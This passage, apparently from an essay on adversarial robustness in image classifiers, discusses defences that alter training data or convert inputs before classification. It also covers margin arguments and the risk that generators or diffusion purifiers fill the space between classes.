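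The benefit of altered training images may also be narrow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports fine-tuning ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of them covered with geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes but not new colours.

### What to preserve and what to change

A defence that moves away from the original data distribution must still handle inputs from it, because users will keep submitting ordinary photographs. One option is to train the classifier on altered images and use it on ordinary ones, but this lowers accuracy, as it did with the robust datasets. The other is to convert every input before classifying it, as AutoGAN does.

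A defence that converts an image x with G and then classifies the result with f is itself a classifier of ordinary images, f(G(x)). If it is accurate and robust, the original distribution allows an accurate and robust classifier. A successful reshaping defence would therefore disprove the claim that the distribution makes every classifier vulnerable. Standard training on the distribution might still produce vulnerable classifiers, but in that case changing the training is another remedy.

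Conversion can also help the attacker. If G stretches distances by a factor of at most s, and f has a margin of m around the converted image, then no perturbation shorter than m/s can change the answer. Multiplying every pixel value by 10 makes both the margin and the attacker's perturbation ten times as large, so m/s stays the same. To help the defender, the conversion has to shrink the attacker's changes more than it shrinks the differences between classes.

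Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the distribution of inputs, the features that predict their labels and the gaps between classes. There is good reason to keep the distribution of inputs, because it matches the inputs the classifier will receive in use, and data that imitates it more closely has made adversarial training more effective.

Keeping every predictive feature is riskier because some are fragile. In the example with many weak features, a classifier that ignores the fragile ones loses a few points of accuracy on natural inputs, but it is robust without any change to the data distribution.

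Gaps within a class are worth filling, as the manifold-gap argument suggests, but the space between two classes should stay empty. If a generator fills that space, an attacker can move an image there and projection will not bring it back. A diffusion purifier that adds too much noise can also carry an image across the space and return a clean-looking picture of the wrong class.
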